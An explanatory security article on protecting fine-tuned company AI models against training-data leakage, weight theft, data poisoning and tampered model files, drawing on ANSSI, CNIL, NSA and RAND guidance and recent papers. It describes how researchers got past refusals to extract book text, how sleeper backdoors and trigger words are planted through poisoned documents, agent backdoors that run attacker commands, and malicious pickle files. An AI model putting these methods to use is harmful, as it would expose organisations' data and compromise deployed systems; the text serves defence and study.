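When an HR officer asks about a salary, the conversation history and logs may keep a copy of the answer. NCSC and CISA tell organisations to treat logs as sensitive data and to handle generated content according to the sensitivity of the material used to produce it. If the company later retrains the model on these conversations, the salaries enter the weights, and the problems of the first design return.

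Users can combine permitted answers to work out information they are not allowed to see. Suppose managers may ask an assistant for a team's average pay, but not for anyone's individual pay. A team of five earns €40,000 on average, or €200,000 in total. After one person joins, the average is €41,000 and the total €246,000. If nobody else's pay has changed, a manager can work out that the newcomer earns €46,000, although the assistant never showed an individual record.

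### How much training data can users extract?

Recent experiments show that ANSSI's assumption about access to training data is reasonable, but they don't measure how likely a particular company's records are to leak.

In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue exactly as in the original. Two models complied immediately. For the other two, the researchers sent many slightly altered versions of the request until one got past the safeguards. They then kept asking for more text and compared the result with the book, counting only long passages that matched almost word for word.

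For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, they obtained these results:

| Model | Altered requests needed | Share of the book extracted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% |

GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter. Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each model, choosing those that extracted the most text, so the figures are not a ranking. They tried eleven copyrighted books, and most attempts produced 10% of the book or less. Ninety days after they informed the suppliers, the method still worked on some systems. The suppliers have since released newer models, which the experiment did not cover.

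A famous novel is much easier to extract from a model than a salary record. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) cites a finding by Carlini and colleagues that memorisation increases with the size of the model, the number of times an example appears in the training data, and the amount of context in the prompt. A popular book probably appears many times on the Internet, while a salary may appear in only one file. However, fine-tuning often passes over a small dataset several times, and an employee curious about a colleague's salary already knows the colleague's name and job title, which can be used as context in the prompt.

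*Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) describes another experiment, closer to fine-tuning, on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Late in training, developers train such models on example conversations, using special markers to show where each turn begins. Because the markers first appear at this stage, the researchers could use them to make the models repeat many prompts from the training data. An employee who sees only a chat window usually can't enter these markers, but someone who has copied the weights can.

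A model can have a high extraction rate without having memorized the text. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) gives the example of asking a model to repeat a passage. Capable models do this just as well with text they never saw in training, because they copy it from the prompt. The paper therefore recommends comparing extraction rates for training text with those for similar text that was not in the training data. Ahmed and colleagues' main result is hard to explain by copying, because they supplied only the opening of each book.

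A model may give an accountant's salary correctly without having memorised it, because the salary is close to what most accountants earn. To test for memorisation, a company could invent 100 employees with random salaries and put 50 of them in the fine-tuning data. If the model gives the right salary for 20 of those 50 but only one of the other 50, it has memorised records. If it gets about the same number right in both groups, the test has found no sign of memorisation, although a more skilful attacker might still extract some of the data.

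CNIL considers other parts of the system, such as backups and interfaces, the most likely source of risk today, and notes that exploiting a software flaw can be easier than attacking the model. A salary file on the training server therefore needs protection even if the model has memorised none of it.

### What anonymised and synthetic data can solve

A company can reduce the harm from a leak by removing personal details before training. CNIL mentions deleting some of the data, making values less precise and adding random changes. The company can also use synthetic data, which software generates to resemble the original records. CNIL recommends using fictitious or synthetic data where real data isn't necessary, such as in security tests.

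For many uses this is enough. An assistant that only has to explain how payslips work can learn from invented payslips. But deleting names doesn't always hide people. If the company has only one finance director, a record with that job title identifies them. ANSSI warns of three ways to recover information from anonymised or synthetic data:

- In re-identification, an attacker matches the records with another dataset, such as a staff directory.
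- Membership inference shows whether a particular person's record was in the data. This can be damaging in itself if the data lists, for example, employees with salary debts.
- Attribute inference reveals a missing detail, such as a salary, from details the attacker already has.

Synthetic data can expose the real records it is made from, because a generator that has memorised a record may reproduce it. ANSSI warns against using public AI tools to make synthetic datasets, since a company might have to send those tools the sensitive records it wants to protect.

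Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's data, M the training procedure and S any set of possible results. The procedure is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

Under differential privacy with ε = 0.1, the presence of one person's data can raise the probability of any result by at most about 10.5%, so an attacker who studies the model learns little about whether that person was in the data. Developers achieve this by adding random noise during training, and a smaller ε usually makes the model less accurate. If each employee has twelve payslips in the data, the guarantee must cover all twelve together, because protecting one payslip at a time gives the employee much weaker protection.

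Differential privacy doesn't hide facts that many records share, such as the pay scale for a whole grade. NCSC and CISA mention it as one option, but warn that theoretical guarantees can be difficult or expensive to apply. Encryption during training can hide the records from whoever runs the training machines, but the finished model may still have memorised them.

### Why stolen weights matter

According to *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the US research organisation RAND (2024), the weights of the most advanced models are an attractive target because they are the product of enormous spending on data, research and computing power. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids these costs and pays only to run the model, which RAND estimated costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

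The thief can also run the model on their own computer, where the supplier can't filter questions, limit their number or close the account. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* quotes the cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos, who calls the safeguards on open-weight models "effectively meaningless" because users can bypass them. A thief can do the same with a stolen model, and the supplier can't recall the copy.

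An ordinary company that runs an open-weight model unchanged gains nothing by keeping the weights secret, because anyone can download the same files. But if it fine-tunes the model on confidential contracts, anyone who steals the new weights can try to extract the contracts for as long as they like, with no filter to block the attempts or log to record them.

### RAND's security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from password theft and bribery to armed break-ins. It then defined five security levels, each meant to protect against a more capable attacker than the last. Each level also requires all the measures from the levels below it.

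| Level | Attacks it should probably stop | Examples of additional measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts and untargeted attacks | Multifactor authentication, least privilege, access logs |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals | Weights only on servers, encryption keys in a dedicated system, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access to weights only through restricted software, approval by several people, limits on queries per account |
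| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption of weights during use |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for stored weights, supervised access for everyone |

For SL5, RAND claims only that a system "could plausibly" stop such operations. It also calls for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, so that one failure doesn't expose the weights. In 2024, it considered SL5 unachievable at the time. These are expert judgements about what would work, and RAND calls the levels a rough tool rather than a complete standard.

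The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states. Some wanted no more than a few dozen people to have access to the weights, but others considered this limit unnecessary or unworkable.

Limits on outgoing data were controversial too, and their value depends on the size of the model. With a limit of one megabyte per second, copying a one-terabyte model takes more than eleven days, which gives the security team time to notice. A small model with eight billion weights at two bytes each is 16 gigabytes, which a thief could copy in about four and a half hours. A company with a small fine-tuned model should therefore rely more on restricting who can reach the files.

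#### Updates since 2024

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) turns one of RAND's levels into a detailed list of 262 proposed controls, adapted from a general NIST catalogue. The controls address 31 of the more feasible attacks, and RAND designed them for organisations to introduce in stages within six to twelve months. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, the first revision of a standard for AI data centres, covers the highest level and uses RAND's terms.

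Protecting the weights doesn't protect the knowledge used to create them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the five-level approach to methods for improving AI systems. An employee can reveal such a method in a short conversation, so the paper recommends dividing the knowledge and sharing each part only with people who need it.

An attacker can also imitate a model without access to its files. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the answers of an existing one. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that, according to the three US agencies, six China-based AI firms used large-scale campaigns to copy capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. Vaults and encrypted disks don't prevent this. RAND's limit on queries per account can slow it down,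 but an attacker can get around the limit by using many accounts.

### What the agencies ask for

The agencies and RAND agree on least privilege but differ in what they most want to protect.

| Publisher | Administrators and developers | Users and training data | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANSSI | Approved operations, dedicated accounts and workstations, temporary tokens | Train only on data that users may see | Specific protection for confidential models in untrusted environments |
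| CNIL | List of privileged users, logs and their analysis | Anonymise, separate and restrict personal data | Restrict access to authorised people |
| NCSC and CISA | Access controls in research, development and deployment | Control what data the system can reach | Protect against direct copying and against extraction through queries |
| NSA and partners (2024) | Strict access controls | Mainly protection of the deployed system | Vault, separate enclave or hardware security module |
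| RAND | Several approvals and monitoring from SL3 | Outside its main scope | Measures for each type of attacker |

ANSSI gives the clearest rule for users, because R18 specifies what a company should leave out of the training data. It is less specific about weights. Under R7, the organisation "can" include them in its confidentiality analysis, but this should be mandatory for a company whose fine-tuned model contains confidential data.

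Most of RAND's higher levels would be excessive for such a company. SL1 and the basic measures of SL2 are a reasonable starting point, and they overlap with R10. RAND's separate list of deployment controls is similar and includes encrypting the weights and restricting access by role and privilege. If disgruntled employees or organised criminals are a serious concern, the company can add SL3 measures, starting with requiring a second person to approve any export of the weights.

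## How can training data be protected against poisoning?

If the company fine-tunes its assistant on old support tickets, a customer without an account on its systems can influence the model by writing a ticket. Access controls on the training server don't prevent this, because the company wants customers to write tickets. An attacker can poison the training data through these tickets or create another way in.

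### From the source to the training run

Suppose the company trains a model on 10,000 tickets and a public dataset downloaded from the Internet. Poisoned data can enter at any step before training.

| Step | How poison can enter | What can help |
|---|---|---|
| Customers write tickets and strangers write web pages | An attacker contributes harmful text like anyone else | Choice of sources, review of the content |
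| A publisher or the company collects the material | An attacker edits a page just before collection | A delay for review |
| The company downloads the public dataset | The content has changed since the publisher listed it | Hashes from the publisher |
| Data specialists store, clean and combine the files | An intruder or employee edits them, or a tampered script does | Access controls, signatures, a record of changes |
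| The training program reads the files | An intruder swaps a file shortly before the run | A last check of the hash or signature |

In R4, ANSSI recommends mapping all external data sources and assessing how far the organisation can trust each one. This includes the datasets used to measure a model's performance, since an attacker who controls the test questions could make a bad model look good. For the assessment, ANSSI refers readers to CNIL's criteria and to *Datasheets for Datasets*, which proposes a way to document how a dataset was created. R4 sets no minimum level of trust, so the organisation has to decide which sources to reject.

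R4 covers data that the organisation doesn't manage. Read literally, it excludes the ticket archive, which the company manages but outsiders write. The company should apply R4 to the archive anyway, because the risk of poisoning depends on who can write the text.

R19, which covers the later steps, asks the organisation to protect the integrity of the training data throughout the training cycle, for example by systematically checking the hash or digital signature of each file or compressed archive. A digital signature is cryptographic proof that the holder of a particular key approved a file and that it hasn't changed since. A single hash for the whole archive is enough to detect a change and stop a training run, but separate hashes also show which file changed.

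### What the US-led guidance adds

R4 and R19 take up only a few lines each. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, is much more detailed. It is mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work, and it covers three areas of risk:

- The data supply chain includes everything an organisation gets from others. Bad data can also arrive inside a model that somebody else trained on it.
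- Maliciously modified data is the guide's term for poisoned data. The chapter also deals with accidental faults, such as duplicates, missing descriptions and unrepresentative samples.
- Data drift means that the data a system receives in use gradually becomes different from the data its developers trained it on. This happens without an attacker, for example when the company launches new products that no old ticket mentions.

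The guide then recommends ten steps, some of which mainly protect the data against theft.

| Step | What it involves | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reliable sources and provenance | Use authoritative sources and record where data came from and what happened to it | Against poisoning |
| 2. Integrity in storage and transport | Compute and check hashes | Against poisoning |
| 3. Digital signatures | Sign the original data and every revision | Against poisoning |
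| 4. Trusted infrastructure | Check every access request and process data in protected enclaves | Both |
| 5. Classification and access controls | Match protection to sensitivity | Both |
| 6. Encryption | Encrypt data in storage, in transit and during processing | Against theft |
| 7. Secure storage | Use certified storage devices | Against theft |
| 8. Privacy techniques | Mask personal details or use differential privacy, for example | Against theft |
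| 9. Secure deletion | Erase drives before reusing or discarding them | Against theft |
| 10. Regular risk assessments | Repeat the analysis as threats change | Both |

To track provenance, NSA and its partners recommend a signed database that lets people add entries but not alter old ones. If a data specialist removes customers' names from the tickets, the specialist signs the cleaned version and adds it as a new entry. If somebody later finds a poisoned ticket, the company can trace where it came from and which training runs used it. NSA and its partners also recommend that the training program verify the database's certificate at the start of each run. A failed check should stop the run and lead to an audit of the whole database.

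Step 4 relies on Zero Trust, an approach in which a system checks all access requests, even those from inside the organisation's own network. Enclaves are protected areas where a program can process data out of reach of other software on the machine. Both make it harder for an intruder to change the tickets between storage and training.

If a company starts from another developer's model, NSA and its partners want that developer to certify that the training data contained no known compromised data. The word "known" makes this certification much weaker, because a developer who never checked for poisoned data could honestly provide it. Evidence of how the developer filtered the data, which the agencies' guide calls the ideal, would be more useful.

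### Two ways to poison data from the web

Until 2023, most research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could already change the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) described two ways an attacker could gain that ability without a break-in.

#### Split-view poisoning

Publishers of very large image collections often can't distribute the images because of storage costs, privacy or copyright. Instead, they publish a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images. In split-view poisoning, the user receives something different from what the publisher saw. An attacker can cause this by buying an expired domain name and putting new content at the old addresses.

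Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could buy control of about 40,000 of the roughly 400 million images in the LAION-400M dataset (0.01%) for $60 a year. They tested a smaller attack by replacing 1,000 images in their own copy and training an image-recognition model on it. The model misclassified a chosen image in 60% of their tests. In a second experiment, which aimed to make a safety filter reject a harmless image, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time.

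The researchers also bought some expired domains, served no images from them and counted the requests. Over six months, they recorded more than 800 dataset downloads that an attacker who owned the domains could have poisoned. They searched two datasets for signs of such an attack and found none.

#### Frontrunning poisoning

Many developers train on copies of Wikipedia that the site publishes twice a month. In frontrunning poisoning, an attacker edits a page just before the copying program reaches it. Volunteers usually undo vandalism quickly, but the published copy still contains the harmful text.

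The program went through the articles in a fixed order, so Carlini and colleagues could usually predict when it would reach an article to within about half an hour. About a third of corrections took longer than an hour. From these figures, they estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of the English Wikipedia. For 35 other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. They made no edits and expected editing limits and account blocks to keep a real attacker well below these figures.

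#### What has changed since

After the researchers contacted the publishers, six of the datasets added hashes of the images, and the most popular download program gained an option to check them. However, three large datasets released after the paper's first version had no hashes. Publishing hashes also isn't enough if download programs don't check them. Two collections of face images already had hashes, but nearly all the programs used to download the images ignored the hashes.

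A strict hash check also discards web content that has changed for harmless reasons. In one collection from 2018, 2.9 million images were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. The check would discard all the rest, though most had probably just been resized or recompressed. Carlini and colleagues considered a more tolerant hash, which ignores small changes to an image, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to pass this check too.

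For Wikipedia, *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* suggested copying the articles in random order or holding each copy back while editors correct it. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism corrected in time from 50% to 90%. The NSA and its partners adopted both suggestions in 2025 but still called split-view and frontrunning poisoning viable threats. The prices and percentages date from 2022 and 2023, so they show that these attacks were cheap then but not what they cost now.

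Datasets taken from the open web are even harder to protect, because there is no approved original to compute a hash from and no editor checks the pages. The NSA and its partners suggest trusting an item only if it appears on many different websites. They advise organisations not to use such data for now if they can't check it properly.

### How many documents does an attacker need?

Whether 0.01% of a dataset is a lot depends on how much poisoned data a model can absorb without harm. Researchers used to describe this amount as a percentage of the training data, which suggested that large models were safer because they train on more data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) tested this assumption. The research team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

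They trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. The standard amount of data was about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger, the word SUDO in angle brackets, and then gibberish made of random tokens. The documents were meant to create a backdoor that would make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. They also varied the amount of clean data and repeated each combination three times, training 72 models in total.

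The researchers measured the effect by giving each model 300 text openings, with and without the trigger, and comparing the perplexity of what it wrote. Perplexity measures how hard a text is to predict. A value of 50 means that each token is about as hard to guess as one of 50 equally likely options. When the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the text was visibly damaged. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 for every model size, but with 100 documents the attack failed.

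An average poisoned document had 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000. Dividing this by the standard amount of training data gives the poisoned share:

| Model | Training data | Calculation | Poisoned share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion tokens | 420,000 ÷ 12,000,000,000 | 0.0035% |
| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion tokens | 420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 | 0.00016% |

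The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but 250 malicious documents were enough to poison either one. If success had depended on the malicious share of the training data, an attacker would have needed about 5,400 documents to poison the largest model.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is closer to the company's situation. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger. With between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, the attack worked more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. That many poisoned examples would be less than 1% of the company's 10,000 tickets.

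#### The limits of the experiment

Writing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a more complicated one might need more poisoned documents. The largest model tested was also small by current standards. The researchers put the poisoned documents straight into the training data, whereas a real attacker has to get them through collection and filtering.

The main experiment also stopped before the later training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. In smaller tests, Souly and colleagues found that such training could weaken a backdoor. Around 100 examples of German questions with English answers reduced the rate of language switching in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and similar training almost eliminated it in an open model. But these examples targeted the exact behaviour the researchers had planted, and a developer who doesn't know what the backdoor does can't write them.

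#### Later studies

A year later, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) tested whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives later training. The researchers trained three models on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then trained the models further, on clean data only, to act as agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make an agent run a command chosen by the attacker. The researchers made 32 attempts per request and counted the attack as successful if at least one attempt contained that command.

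| Model size | Trigger resembling ordinary text | Rare trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion parameters | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These figures are higher than they would be for single attempts. An agent that ran the command 8% of the time would have about a 93% chance of running it at least once in 32 independent attempts. Still, an attacker may need only one success, and a deployed agent gets many requests.

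This experiment used 100 million tokens of poison, about 240 times as many as in the 250 documents used by Souly and colleagues. The largest model still ran the command in some cases when the researchers cut the poison to 0.0005% of the training data, or 500,000 tokens. Because all three models were trained on the same amount of data, the experiment can't show whether the number or the share of poisoned documents matters. It does show that later training on clean data doesn't reliably remove a backdoor.

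*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), by contrast, reports that the effect of poisoning persisted less in larger models. Poisoned public discussions made models prefer one named person or thing over another, without a trigger. After later training, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and the two largest kept less than 15%. The results may differ because a changed preference shows up in ordinary answers, where later training can correct it, while a backdoor stays inactive until its trigger appears. The models were also smaller, with at most 1.3 billion parameters.

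*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that sensitivity to poisoned text depends on the model's size and on how far training has progressed, so the 250-document figure shouldn't be treated as universal. None of these three studies repeated the 250-document experiment on larger models, and the number for today's largest models remains unknown. Security teams still can't assume that training data is safe because only a tiny percentage of it is poisoned.

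### What a hash detects and what it misses

The company exports its tickets on Monday, records the file's hash and starts training on Friday. The table shows what happens in three cases, using made-up, shortened hashes.

| When does a harmful ticket enter the file? | Hash on Monday | Hash on Friday | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 7c1e | 7c1e | Passes |
| On Wednesday, when an intruder edits the file | 7c1e | b920 | Fails |
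| In March, when an attacker sends it through the support form | 45d8 | 45d8 | Passes |

The third file passes because it was already poisoned on Monday, just as a model passes if its backdoor was there before export.

If the intruder on Wednesday can also overwrite the recorded hash, the check on Friday will pass. If the file is signed, the intruder would also need the company's private key. A signature doesn't help in the third case, because the data specialist who signs the file on Monday also signs the ticket from March.

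The publisher's hash stops one of the two attacks on web data, split-view poisoning, in which the content changes after the publisher has seen it. It doesn't stop the other, frontrunning, because the harmful edit is already in the copy when anyone computes a hash.

R19 therefore protects against intruders and corrupt files, and the company needs something else against harmful contributors.

### Can other checks close the gap?

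#### Source checks

The company can limit who contributes tickets and how many. It might use only tickets from paying customers, or accept no more than five from any one account. With the five-ticket limit, an attacker would need ten accounts to place 50 poisoned tickets. Provenance records make such limits possible and help with cleaning up after an attack. They can't show that a ticket is harmless, since the attacker may be a real customer or may have taken over a customer's account.

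The company could also train only on the answers its own staff wrote, or on tickets that staff have rewritten. This takes more work but removes most of the text that outsiders control.

#### Filtering

A filter would probably catch the gibberish documents that Souly and colleagues used, since random tokens look nothing like normal writing. Other poisoned text is harder to spot. It was an ordinary German translation in the same team's language-switching experiments, and Hu and colleagues planted backdoors with normal prose. NSA and its partners say they can't prescribe a precise method for filtering very large datasets, and they call such filtering "a best-effort endeavor".

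A filter that misses some poisoned documents can still be worthwhile. If it removed 150 of the 250 gibberish documents, 100 would remain, and the attack failed with 100. But an attacker who expects the filter can plant more, and nobody knows how many documents other backdoors require.

#### Anomaly detection

Anomaly detection looks for items that differ statistically from the rest. NSA and its partners recommend using it before training, but in a large dataset it can produce many false alarms. Souly and colleagues' largest dataset would contain about 155 million documents if all of them were as long as the poisoned ones. A detector that wrongly flagged one harmless document in 1,000 would flag about 155,000, along with at most 250 poisoned ones. That is too many to read, but a developer could discard them all and lose only about 0.1% of the documents. The bigger problem is that the detector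 would miss poisoned documents that aren't unusual enough to flag.

Fine-tuning data is small enough for people to read some of it. Suppose 50 of the 10,000 tickets in a fine-tuning dataset are poisoned and an employee reads a random 500. The chance that the sample contains at least one poisoned ticket is about 1 − 0.95<sup>50</sup>, or 92%. The employee still has to recognise it, which is easier if several tickets contain the same odd phrase.

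#### Adding clean data and watching the results

NSA and its partners also suggest adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples, but in experiments by Souly and colleagues, the amount of clean data mixed in with the poison hardly affected the attacks. Training on clean data after the poisoned data worked better. In one fine-tuning experiment, 100,000 clean examples reduced the backdoor's success to almost zero. Hu and colleagues later showed that this doesn't always work.

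Another suggestion is to run several models and use the answer most of them give. This can help if only some of them were trained on poisoned data, but not if the company trained them all on the same tickets.

Under the guidance, operators should monitor the system's accuracy once it is in use. Slow changes suggest drift, and sudden ones suggest an attack. Monitoring could reveal poisoning that makes a model worse at everything, but it is unlikely to reveal a backdoor, because the poisoned models in both studies did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests. When the trigger was absent, Hu and colleagues saw the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of answers.

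A company that fine-tunes a model can best protect its training data by choosing and limiting the sources, because this doesn't depend on recognising the poison and is practical with a small dataset. Filtering and sampling the data are sensible additions. A developer who trains on the open web has less choice of sources and has to rely more on filtering.

### Why a model shouldn't learn from its users directly

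Some systems use online learning, in which the model's weights change as users' messages arrive. ANSSI advises avoiding this as far as possible and, in R21, strongly recommends not retraining a model directly in production.

Online learning removes nearly every opportunity for the checks described so far. A message can alter the weights before anyone has read it. There is no finished dataset to sample or to hash under R19, and no fixed version of the model to test. Anyone can send a public chatbot as many messages as the service allows, and an attacker may need fewer than 100. How easily an attacker can poison the model depends on what it learns from. In the fine-tuning experiments, the researchers controlled both the questions and the answers, while a user normally controls only the questions. Users can have more influence if the model also learns from their ratings, because a group could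 rate harmful answers highly.

ANSSI points out that most models don't need constant adjustment. It accepts retraining at fixed intervals, such as every month, or when performance falls below a threshold, when the training data is out of date or when the organisation asks for it. Each time, the new version has to go through all three phases:

- In the training phase, staff select the new tickets and questions, check them and record the hash of the finished dataset.
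- In the deployment phase, they compare the new version with the old one on the same questions. A sudden change in answers about one product, for example, could lead them back to a group of suspicious tickets.
- In the production phase, the company can return to the last version trained without the poison if somebody discovers it later.

Tests can miss a backdoor, so the choice of training data matters most. The NSA and its partners want organisations to protect user feedback as strictly as other training data and to retest the model whenever they add feedback.

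Regular retraining is also the usual remedy for drift, so a company can't avoid the risk by never using new data. But a fixed retraining date lets an attacker time the poisoning, as the schedule of Wikipedia's copies does. If the company retrains on the first of each month, it could leave out tickets from the previous two weeks and use only those that support staff have read and closed. The model would be slightly less up to date, but staff would have time to notice a wave of strange tickets before it reached the training data.

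## How can model files and software be protected against tampering?

To build its assistant, the company downloads a model that somebody else trained, fine-tunes it and runs it with third-party software libraries. Carefully selecting support tickets doesn't help if one of these files is malicious. A downloaded model can be dangerous in three ways, and each needs its own safeguard.

| Threat | Main measure | What can still go wrong |
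|---|---|---|
| The model file runs malicious code when a program loads it | A file format that stores only data (R6) | The weights may contain a backdoor |
| Somebody alters a sound model after its release | Hashes and digital signatures (R20) | The model may have been unsafe before anyone signed it |
| The supplier trained the model to misbehave | An audit, or no use in critical applications | The audit may miss the backdoor |

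Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends ordinary malware scanners as the first defence against malicious code in model files. These scanners are little use against a backdoor in the weights, because it contains no code, only numbers like the other weights.

### Model files that run code

To share a model, a developer has to save the objects in a program's memory to a file. Many developers have used pickle for this, a module that comes with the programming language Python. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the objects, which Python follows when it loads the file. Some instructions can call functions chosen by whoever wrote the file. An attacker can use one to run operating-system commands that download malware or copy passwords. The remaining instructions can then rebuild a working model, so the data specialist who loaded the file notices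 nothing. The malicious code runs with the specialist's access rights, which include access to the training files.

Safetensors is a format without executable instructions. The file starts with a description of each block of numbers, including its name, size and position. The rest is the numbers themselves, which the loading program copies into memory. In R6, ANSSI recommends secure formats such as safetensors and says organisations should forbid insecure ones such as pickle. It prefers formats that strictly separate a model's parameters from executable code.

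Some models need Python scripts from their supplier as well as the weights, and these scripts can be unsafe even when the weight file is safe. The company should review them or choose a model that doesn't need any. If a model is available only as a pickle file, somebody usually has to load it once to convert it to a safer format. The safest place to do this is a machine with no stored passwords or network connection, which the company erases afterwards.

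Since version 2.6, PyTorch, a widely used library for building models, has by default accepted only number arrays and other safe types from pickle files, according to the blog Hive Security. Developers can switch this restriction off, and older versions are still in use, so it doesn't replace R6.

#### Malicious models on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a public website where developers share models. It checks uploaded files with several scanners, including Picklescan, which looks for functions on a list of dangerous ones. In early 2025, the security firm ReversingLabs reported two malicious models that the scanners had not flagged. According to heise's *Hugging Face*, two other scanners found no problem, and Picklescan apparently didn't recognise the files as pickles.

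The attackers had compressed the models with 7z instead of ZIP, the format PyTorch normally uses. The pickle files were also broken, which Picklescan couldn't handle. Python still ran the malicious instructions when someone loaded the files, because those instructions came before the broken part.

The model that heise describes looked like a test of the technique rather than a finished attack. Hugging Face removed the models and updated Picklescan, according to PointGuard AI's *Malicious ML Models Discovered on Hugging Face*. But researchers at another firm, Checkmarx, found functions that could run code and weren't on Picklescan's list. CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles* quotes ReversingLabs' criticism that such lists can't adapt to new threats. Forbidding the format, as R6 does, avoids having to list every dangerous function.

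It is hard to say how common malicious models are. The Next Web (2026) reports that the security firm Protect AI scanned more than four million models on Hugging Face and found about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 of them, or about 1.3%. A suspicious file isn't necessarily malicious. Another firm, JFrog, found more than 100 models that could run any code an attacker wanted. Both firms sell security products, and neither figure measures how many people loaded a harmful file.

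### Models altered after release

An intruder who can write to the company's model storage could replace the weights with a backdoored safetensors file, which would load normally and contain no code. R20 therefore recommends protecting the integrity of trained model files and every other file the system needs, such as scripts and programs, and checking regularly that nobody has altered them.

R20 doesn't specify how often to check. A sensible minimum is to compare hashes when a model arrives, when the company releases it and whenever the production server loads it. A scheduled check is useful for files that the server rarely loads, such as the previous version kept for emergencies. The checks are quick. A computer that processes one gigabyte per second can hash a 16-gigabyte model in 16 seconds and a one-terabyte model in about 17 minutes.

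#### Signing a model

As with training data, a digital signature gives better protection than a hash alone. A model usually consists of several files, so the signer lists all the files with their hashes and then signs the list. Signing only the weights would leave the settings unprotected. These often include a template that puts fixed text around every question, and an attacker could add instructions to the template without changing the weights.

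Anyone may have the public key, which checks signatures, but the private key, which creates them, needs strict protection. For the company assistant, the keys could be divided like this:

- The supplier of the original model keeps its own private key. The company gets the matching public key from somewhere other than the download page, since an attacker who can replace the model there could replace the key as well.
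- The company needs a private key of its own, because fine-tuning changes the weights and the supplier's signature no longer matches. The person who approves releases should control this key, preferably in a hardware security module.
- The production server has only the public key. It can check a model but can't sign one. Server administrators also have to protect this public key, or an intruder could replace it along with the model.

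The data specialists who train the model don't need the private signing key. If the release pipeline signs everything automatically, as many companies would find convenient, an attacker who controls the pipeline can sign a malicious model. Requiring a person to approve each signature takes more time but is practical for a model that changes once a month.

If somebody steals the private signing key, the company has to stop its servers from accepting that key, create a new one and use it to re-sign the untampered versions. It should rehearse these steps, because until it completes them, a valid signature doesn't show that a file is genuine.

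### Models trained to misbehave

A valid signature doesn't show that a model is free of backdoors. A supplier who plants a backdoor can still sign the model, and all the company's checks will pass. An honest supplier may also sign a backdoored model without knowing it, for example if an attacker poisoned the training data.

Since ordinary tests can miss a backdoor and further training may not remove it, researchers have tried to find backdoors without knowing what triggers them.

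#### How a backdoor scanner works

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, present a scanner developed at Microsoft. It uses the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that created the backdoor, and works roughly as follows:

1. The scanner gives the model the special markers that normally open a chat, with no question, and collects what the model writes. A backdoored model often repeats pieces of its poisoned training examples, including the trigger.
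2. It picks out short pieces of this text that could be triggers.
3. It tests these pieces for signs of a trigger. One sign is that the model processes the piece almost separately from the rest of the prompt. Another is that its answer becomes much more predictable.
4. It ranks the pieces by how strongly they show these signs.

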